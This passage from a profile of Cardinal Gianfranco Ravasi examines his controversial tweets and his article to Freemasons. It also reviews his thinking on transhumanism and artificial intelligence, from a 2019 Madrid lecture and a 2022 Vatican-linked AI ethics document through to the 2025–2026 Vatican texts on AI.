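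The words he chose are defensible. The passage from "Space Oddity" includes ground control's farewell to the astronaut, "may God's love be with you", a fitting thing for a priest to say about someone who has just died. "Perfect Day" ends with a warning that you will reap what you sow, which echoes Paul's letter to the Galatians. Ravasi did not quote that part, though a biblical scholar would probably recognise it. The headlines were also misleading, because a cardinal's tweet is not a statement by the Holy See.

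The critics still had a point about the form, because a tweet had room for the quotation and the musician's name but not for the explanation Ravasi could have given in a column. Many listeners believe that "Perfect Day" is about heroin, and he did not say how he understood the song, so admirers and critics each supplied their own explanation. He attracted less criticism in July 2020, when the film composer Ennio Morricone died and Ravasi spoke about Morricone's deep faith and the spiritual side of his music. Even the College of Cardinals Report found that tribute unobjectionable.

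### "Dear Masonic Brothers"

In February 2016 *Il Sole 24 Ore* published an article by Ravasi headlined "Dear Masonic Brothers". Freemasons belong to fraternal lodges with their own rituals and degrees of membership. Popes have forbidden Catholics to join since 1738, partly because of the lodges' secrecy and partly because the Church thinks Masonry treats all religions as equally valid. The Vatican's doctrinal department repeated the ban in 1983 and said Catholics who join are in grave sin and may not receive communion.

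Ravasi did not challenge the ban. As the College of Cardinals Report acknowledges, he clearly set out the Church's reasons for holding that a Catholic cannot be a Mason. He then argued that the two sides should still talk, on the basis of shared values such as charitable work, human dignity and opposition to materialism. He also criticised some hardline Catholics for accusing their opponents of Freemasonry without evidence.

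Masons in several countries welcomed the article as a sign of deep unity with Ravasi's kind of Catholicism, and the Grand Orient of Italy, one of the country's main Masonic bodies, put an English translation on its website. Some Catholics were alarmed and wrote to ask him whether he meant "brothers" as Catholics do when they call Protestants "separated brethren", or was a Mason himself. He replied that the newspaper's staff had written the headline and that the text needed no explanation.

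His explanation is plausible, since newspaper editors normally write the headlines. It also fits the content, because a Mason would be unlikely to open a greeting to his lodge by explaining why Catholics may not belong to it. The article was a newspaper piece and could not change Church law, though people sometimes describe it as an official Vatican letter. In 2023 the doctrinal department confirmed that the ban still applied.

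The College of Cardinals Report also mentions that an Italian book, *Dossier Templari 1118-1990*, includes Ravasi's name in a list from a modern order that styles itself after the medieval Knights Templar. The list's heading refers to social, cultural and artistic work for peace and universal fraternity, and Ravasi was by then running a famous library. The listing is weak evidence of any connection with that order, and it does not show that he was a Freemason.

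A better criticism is that Ravasi could have foreseen that both the Masons and his Catholic critics were likely to notice the article's invitation and overlook its refusal. But avoiding the subject for that reason would have meant giving up the kind of dialogue he had promoted for years through the Courtyard of the Gentiles.

### Since 2022

Retirement does not seem to have slowed him much. He still posts regularly on X, where his recent sources have included the Talmud, Adam Smith and Marcel Proust. In 2025 Mondadori published his *Custodire la luce* ("Guarding the Light"), subtitled *Un breviario quotidiano* ("a daily breviary"). Like *Le parole e i giorni* seventeen years earlier, it used the breviary as a model, but this time without the word *laico*, which had caused trouble. *Famiglia Cristiana* was still running his column in autumn 2026.

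He also speaks in public. In June 2026 he discussed the future of humanity with the journalist Roberto Sommella at an event in Rome, which Radio Radicale (2026) recorded. *Premio Zayed Ravasi nella commissione giudicatrice* (2026), a page on the Italian news aggregator Zazoom, links to an announcement that he would give a reading of Genesis in a city square that September.

At the end of September the organisers of the Zayed Award for Human Fraternity named Ravasi as one of five judges for 2027. The $1 million award goes to people and organisations that promote peaceful coexistence. It grew out of a document on human fraternity that Pope Francis and Ahmed al-Tayeb, the Grand Imam of al-Azhar in Cairo, signed in Abu Dhabi in 2019. According to the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm (2026), the other judges are a former president of Portugal, a former president of Iraq who now heads the UN refugee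 agency, Lebanon's first lady and a former speaker of Kazakhstan's senate. The Abu Dhabi Media Office listed Cardinal Tolentino, Ravasi's successor in Rome, among the judges for 2026.

Another Emirati newspaper, Al Bayan (2026), reported that Pope Leo XIV received the judges at the Vatican in December. Ravasi said his years at the Council had shown him how well faith and culture could build bridges between people. He also said the judges shared a responsibility to put the principles of the 2019 document into practice.

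He was much gloomier in an interview with *Corriere della Sera* that RaiNews, the news service of Italy's public broadcaster, reported on 1 December. Zazoom's *Il cardinale Ravasi* (2026) reproduces part of the report, whose headline has him saying that Satan is regaining ground in this phase of history. Ravasi spoke of a basic sickness in human beings, "against all the illusions of the Enlightenment", and of whole peoples becoming aggressive to the point of war. He said that people now have greater means of making evil triumph.

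The tone is not entirely new, as Ravasi once described himself as driven by "Northern pessimism" rather than Mediterranean optimism. But his mention of Satan, which few of *Corriere*'s secular readers will have expected, complicates the College of Cardinals Report's picture of a man who tells secular audiences what they like to hear. The published extracts don't make clear whether he meant a personal devil or was using the name for human evil. He did not try to predict when the world would end but said, borrowing from Jesus, that it would happen when nobody was expecting it.

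## How did artificial intelligence and transhumanism enter his work?

Artificial intelligence came into Ravasi's work through the Council's meetings on science, as one of several technologies that might change human beings. In 2017 the Council devoted its plenary assembly to "The Future of Humanity: New Challenges to Anthropology". Anthropology here means the Church's account of what a human being is. Panellists discussed the state of research in genetics, neuroscience and artificial intelligence, and its possible uses. The College of Cardinals Report, which summarises the assembly, does not name the panellists or record what the Council's women advisers contributed.

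In his closing address, Ravasi applied to scientists Socrates' saying that the unexamined life is not worth living. He thought gene editing and interventions in the brain sounded almost like science fiction, and he wanted the Church to study them closely so that it would not be left out of the discussion. His most specific fear was that gene editing might go beyond treating disease and produce "a new human phenotype", a different kind of human body, which would turn humanity from a guardian of nature into a "kind of creator".

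He also complained of "an era of bulimia in the means, and atrophy in the ends", in which people keep acquiring new powers while losing their sense of what the powers are for. This is not an argument against any particular technology, nor is it a guide to which ends are good.

The Council returned to biotechnology in April 2018, when it co-sponsored a conference in the Vatican's Synod Hall. The College of Cardinals Report mentions the conference only to object that the pop singer Katy Perry spoke from the pope's chair about transcendental meditation for children.

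### The Madrid lecture

Ravasi set out his views on transhumanism at length in a lecture for a conference at Comillas, the Jesuit university in Madrid, on 29–31 May 2019. *Avvenire* printed an extract on 28 May, *«Transumano» o «postumano», purché resti umano. Oltre il sogno del Golem* (Ravasi, 2019). The Spanish philosophy journal *Pensamiento* later published a longer text, *Una mirada panorámica y simbólica sobre el transhumanismo* (Ravasi, 2022). Both publications therefore present the same argument, which dates from 2019. According to *Avvenire*, he was due to close the conference, but *Pensamiento* describes the lecture as introductory.

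Ravasi begins with *veloziferisch*, in Spanish *velocifero*, a word Goethe coined in a letter of 1825 by combining "velocity" with "Lucifer". Goethe was describing an age that lets nothing ripen, in which each moment swallows the one before. Ravasi adds that the devil in Goethe's *Faust* tempts Faust towards this restlessness, although Faust ends by longing for one beautiful moment that would last. Ravasi finds the same hurry in the modern fondness for the prefix "post-", as in "postmodern" and "posthuman".

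He sees transhumanism as growing out of postmodernity, a culture in which shared moral and religious reference points have eroded. Drawing on the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, he argues that secularisation has changed what people are able to feel, as well as reducing belief and practice. He cites T. S. Eliot, who thought the crisis lay more in our failure to share our ancestors' emotions than in our failure to share their beliefs about God. This partly explains why he discusses poets and novelists at such length in a lecture on technology.

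Ravasi accepts genetic research that aims to eliminate disease, considers regenerative medicine important, and has no doubt that intelligent machines benefit medicine, industry and administration. He is uneasy about using technology to redesign people rather than heal them. He asks whether people with radically altered genomes would still belong to our species, and what would happen to a society divided between enhanced people and "normal" ones.

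The religious version of the problem comes from Genesis. In the first chapter, God makes human beings in his own image, which Ravasi takes to mean that they act as his viceroys on earth. In the third, the serpent tempts them by promising that they will be "like God". Ravasi asks whether altering the human genome is part of the viceroy's duties or a form of the sin the serpent encouraged, and leaves the question open. The first chapter has already given people a likeness to God, so the fault in the serpent's offer cannot simply be that humans would resemble their creator or share in his work.

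Ravasi is less reliable on the science. The printed text gives the human brain a weight of 120 to 180 grams, about a tenth of the real figure, probably because someone dropped a zero. The error does not affect his argument that if thought and freedom depend on the brain, even as an instrument of the soul, then altering its structure could alter who somebody is.

In 2019, Ravasi's first concern about artificial intelligence was its effect on work. The Bible treats work as part of becoming human, since Adam tills and keeps the garden and names the animals. A person who loses a job to a machine may therefore lose more than an income. Ravasi also noted that some machines could already "appropriate" language and produce information on their own. He asked which moral values programmers could build into a system whose decisions affect people's lives.

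He worried most about "strong" artificial intelligence, meaning machines that could improve themselves and reach some kind of self-awareness. He asked what such a being would think of itself and whether it would recognise that it had an "I". Ravasi treated this as the same thing as artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any intellectual task that a person can. But a machine could match people at every task without being conscious, and it could affect jobs or war before anyone knew whether it was. He did say that strong artificial intelligence needed "a certain demystification" as well as new thought.

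Ravasi used the Golem, named in *Avvenire*'s headline, as his image of an artificial person. In Jewish legend, a golem is a clay figure that a learned man brings to life. The word occurs once in the Hebrew Bible, in Psalm 139, where it refers to the speaker's unformed body before birth. Ravasi saw in the legend the dream of a creature with a will of its own. He said the robots of 2019 lacked such a will because they still depended on human impulses.

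Ravasi's literary sources are most useful when he writes about death. In Psalm 90, a human life lasts seventy years, or eighty for the strongest. Some enthusiasts for technology hope to go on living without ageing, an ambition that Ravasi, following earlier writers, calls "amortal". An amortal body would keep putting death off, whereas an immortal soul passes through death into another kind of life. He compares the hope to a theme in John's Gospel, in which believers already share in eternal life through faith and love. The technological version also places eternal life in the present, but without faith. He also argues that modern societies hide the dying away. He quotes the sociologist Norbert Elias, who wrote that people had never died so quietly and hygienically, or so alone, and he thinks Tolstoy anticipated all of this in *The Death of Ivan Ilyich*.

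### Having a body and being one

Like many writers, Ravasi traces the word "transhumanism" to a 1927 book by the biologist Julian Huxley, though the passage people usually quote comes from a 1957 essay. In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, later Humanity Plus, which made the word the name of a movement. "Posthumanism" is sometimes used as a synonym, but Ravasi prefers to use it for the philosophy behind transhumanism, which no longer puts human beings above the other animals.

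His main objection is that this philosophy treats the body as equipment. We have bodies, in that we can train them or have a surgeon mend them, but we also are our bodies, because we think and act with them. Someone who sees the body only as something we have will feel free to alter it without asking what the change does to the person. Ravasi borrows this distinction partly from twentieth-century philosophers such as Maurice Merleau-Ponty, so a listener does not need to be a Christian to accept it.

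He raises two further criticisms of transhumanism that seem to conflict. He reports that some critics say it takes the division between mind and body in Plato and Descartes to an extreme. He also thinks it can be criticized as a new form of materialism. Both could be true of someone who thinks the mind is a pattern of information that could run on a computer as well as on a brain. But many people who want a better memory or a longer life do not hold this view, and the criticisms hardly apply to them.

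His claim that transhumanists ignore ethics and take little interest in philosophical premises is weaker. Bostrom has written at length about the ethics of enhancement. Julian Savulescu, another philosopher who has defended enhancement for years, was a main speaker at the same Madrid conference. Ravasi might fairly have argued instead that their premises were wrong. He was more generous elsewhere in the lecture, suggesting that the movement could push philosophers to learn more natural science.

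At the end of the lecture, Ravasi tries to rebuild the idea of human nature. The tradition from Aristotle derives what people ought to do from what they are, while the tradition from Kant derives it from the moral law that each person's reason recognises. Ravasi thinks both have lost their influence, leaving social consensus and whatever the authorities decide. He proposes to start again from the dignity of the person, understood through relations with others. He returns for support to Genesis 1:27, where the line about God's image continues "male and female he created them". He takes this to mean that people reflect God in their love for one another, and not only in having a soul.

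He draws some familiar rules from this: we should give each person their due, treat nobody merely as a means, and love our neighbours as ourselves, including those we will never meet. These rules would count heavily against an enhancement that only the rich could afford, or one that left people more isolated. They help less with a memory implant that everyone could have, since people with the implant could love their neighbours as well as anybody else. Ravasi does not discuss such a case.

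### "Distinguish often"

The Courtyard of the Gentiles, the Council's programme for believers and non-believers, has a standing committee of scholars and public figures. The committee, led by Giuliano Amato, a jurist and former Italian prime minister, approved a document on artificial intelligence on 28 October 2022. Ravasi presented it beside his successor, Cardinal Tolentino, at the Italian embassy to the Holy See on 24 November, six days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The merger had already ended Ravasi's presidency of the Council, and he called the event the concluding stage of his service.

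In May 2023 the committee published the document, with essays by individual members, in the Cortile dei Gentili's book *Intelligenza artificiale* (2023). Cinzia Caporale, one of the editors, opened her introduction with a long list of the risks of artificial intelligence, then revealed that ChatGPT had written the list and that she had only translated and polished it. She found the result useful but not entirely convincing. She explained that such systems recombine what they find on the web without separating experts from everyone else.

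The book's subtitle, *distingue frequenter*, comes from a rule of Jesuit schooling: never deny, rarely affirm, distinguish often. At the launch, Monsignor Carlo Maria Polvani, the committee's secretary, said that denying something closes off a road and affirming it too quickly risks a trap, so the safest course is to keep making distinctions.

The committee first examined the term "artificial intelligence", which covers basic research in computing, attempts to simulate human thought, and tools for running factories or watching people. The members thought that using one phrase for all of these caused much public confusion. They saw little ethical difficulty in the growth of knowledge itself, although they did not exempt research from scrutiny. They were much firmer about some applications, and opposed systems that control people's behaviour until they have no real free choice, that strip workers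 of dignity, or that impose an algorithm's model on judges.

The committee wanted binding law for applications like these. It said people should keep meaningful control and avoid delegating too much to machines, and systems should be reliable, traceable, transparent, inclusive and explainable "within the limits of the possible". It did not settle what should happen when nobody can explain how a system reached its answer.

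It took a different approach to research that aims to reproduce human thought or emotion. The members argued that law works best against harms that are certain or likely, and that nobody can yet say how such research might affect future generations. They therefore left it to the conscience of researchers, with help from religious and other moral communities. But the document itself warns that many acts, each of them decent, can add up to a result nobody would defend, such as pollution, so the conscience of individual researchers may not be enough to prevent harm.

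Other speakers used some of the strongest language at the launch. Amato said that there was a limit people must not cross and that they could not "play at being God". In his preface to the book, he wrote that a human being should always make the final decision about using weapons in war or convicting a defendant. Laura Palazzani, a bioethicist who edited the book with Caporale, called the document human-centred and warned that algorithms can make mistakes and be biased about age, sex and ethnicity.

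### What Ravasi said at the launch

Ravasi discussed artificial intelligence that day in an interview with Vatican News, Di Bussolo's *Intelligenza artificiale, servono “una critica fondata e un’adesione sorvegliata”*. He borrowed two terms from his late friend Umberto Eco, whose 1964 book on mass culture divided intellectuals into the "apocalyptic", who saw only decay, and the "integrated", who joined in happily. Ravasi wanted to be neither, and proposed instead the well-founded critique and watchful acceptance quoted in the headline.

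He called artificial intelligence fundamental for work, medicine, research and even relationships. But he expected that machines, after taking over exhausting jobs, would spread into other work and leave large pockets of unemployment. He also worried that the best tools were in the rich North of the world and not in its peripheries, and that war would end up driving much of the development. He asked for ethical judgement above all on "strong" systems with self-awareness and autonomy, the category that had troubled him in Madrid.

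When asked who should keep watch, Ravasi put politics first, specifically international politics. Science came next, because he thought that scientists could ask questions while technology advanced mechanically. He then named the churches and other spiritual movements that defend the human person, and the world of culture. He differed in emphasis from the document he was presenting, because he was describing who ought to be responsible while the committee was guessing at what governments would do. The committee thought it hard to imagine global rules in any realistic future, even among the largest countries, and hoped instead that Europe would provide a model.

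### Does he offer principles?

The College of Cardinals Report objects that Ravasi raises ethical questions about technology but gives no full account of the principles needed to answer them. This seems a fair description of the 2017 address, which is the only evidence the profile gives in its section on artificial intelligence. But in Madrid two years later, Ravasi did offer principles, based on the dignity of the person and on relations with others. He did not say which enhancements these principles permit and which they forbid.

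The Courtyard's book goes further, naming practices to forbid and qualities to require. The committee's members wrote it together, and Caporale edited its successive versions. Ravasi's contribution is a letter of 2 May 2023, signed as the Courtyard's founder, in which he proposes no principles of his own. He thanks his "dear friends" for the concreteness and completeness of "your" work, hopes that the moral questions raised by scientific progress will urgently find answers, and encourages the committee to keep studying.

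Ravasi presented the document in public and had founded the programme that produced it. In the interview he said "we" when describing how the committee had tried to avoid an almost idolatrous worship of the technology while recognising its power for good. He clearly endorsed the document, but other people drafted it. The critics could answer that a cardinal should teach as well as bring people together. But his programme was for people who did not share a faith, and rules issued under his name alone would have shown less about what they could agree on.

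### The later Vatican texts

On 28 January 2025 the Vatican's Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and its Dicastery for Culture and Education issued *Antiqua et nova*, a long note on artificial and human intelligence. The Dicastery for Culture and Education had absorbed Ravasi's Council for Culture in 2022, but the document's notes cite neither him nor the Council. They do cite two other defunct councils, for social communications and for justice and peace, so the Council's disappearance cannot by itself explain the omission.

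The note's nearest link to Ravasi is a 2024 book, *Encountering Artificial Intelligence*, which it recommends twice. Members of a research group at the new dicastery's Centre for Digital Culture wrote the book. This connects the note to the department Ravasi used to run, but not to anything he wrote.

*Antiqua et nova* objects that transhumanists and posthumanists see the body as an obstacle, which is close to Ravasi's complaint about "having" a body. It also puts relations with others near the centre of human life, as he does, and uses the same verses from Genesis about God's image and tilling the earth. But Catholics have taught the unity of body and soul for centuries, and the note supports the point with a 2024 Vatican declaration on human dignity. For Ravasi, posthumanism is mainly the philosophy behind transhumanism, while the note uses the word for people who think that technology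 will change us until we are no longer truly human. Somebody working from his lecture would probably have kept his definition or explained the change.

Pope Leo XIV then made artificial intelligence the subject of an encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching. According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May 2026, and the Vatican published it ten days later. The signing fell on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of workers, which places the new letter in a tradition of social teaching much older than the Council. Ravasi's concern about unemployment belongs to the same tradition, so finding it in the encyclical too would not show that he had influenced the pope.

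Ravasi held a public conversation with Roberto Sommella on 25 June, a month after the encyclical came out. Sommella's association, La Nuova Europa, organised it, and the advertised subjects were artificial intelligence, transhumanism, genetic engineering and the crisis of human relationships. The Radio Radicale recording has no transcript, but its subject tags include Leo XIV, so they may well have discussed the encyclical.
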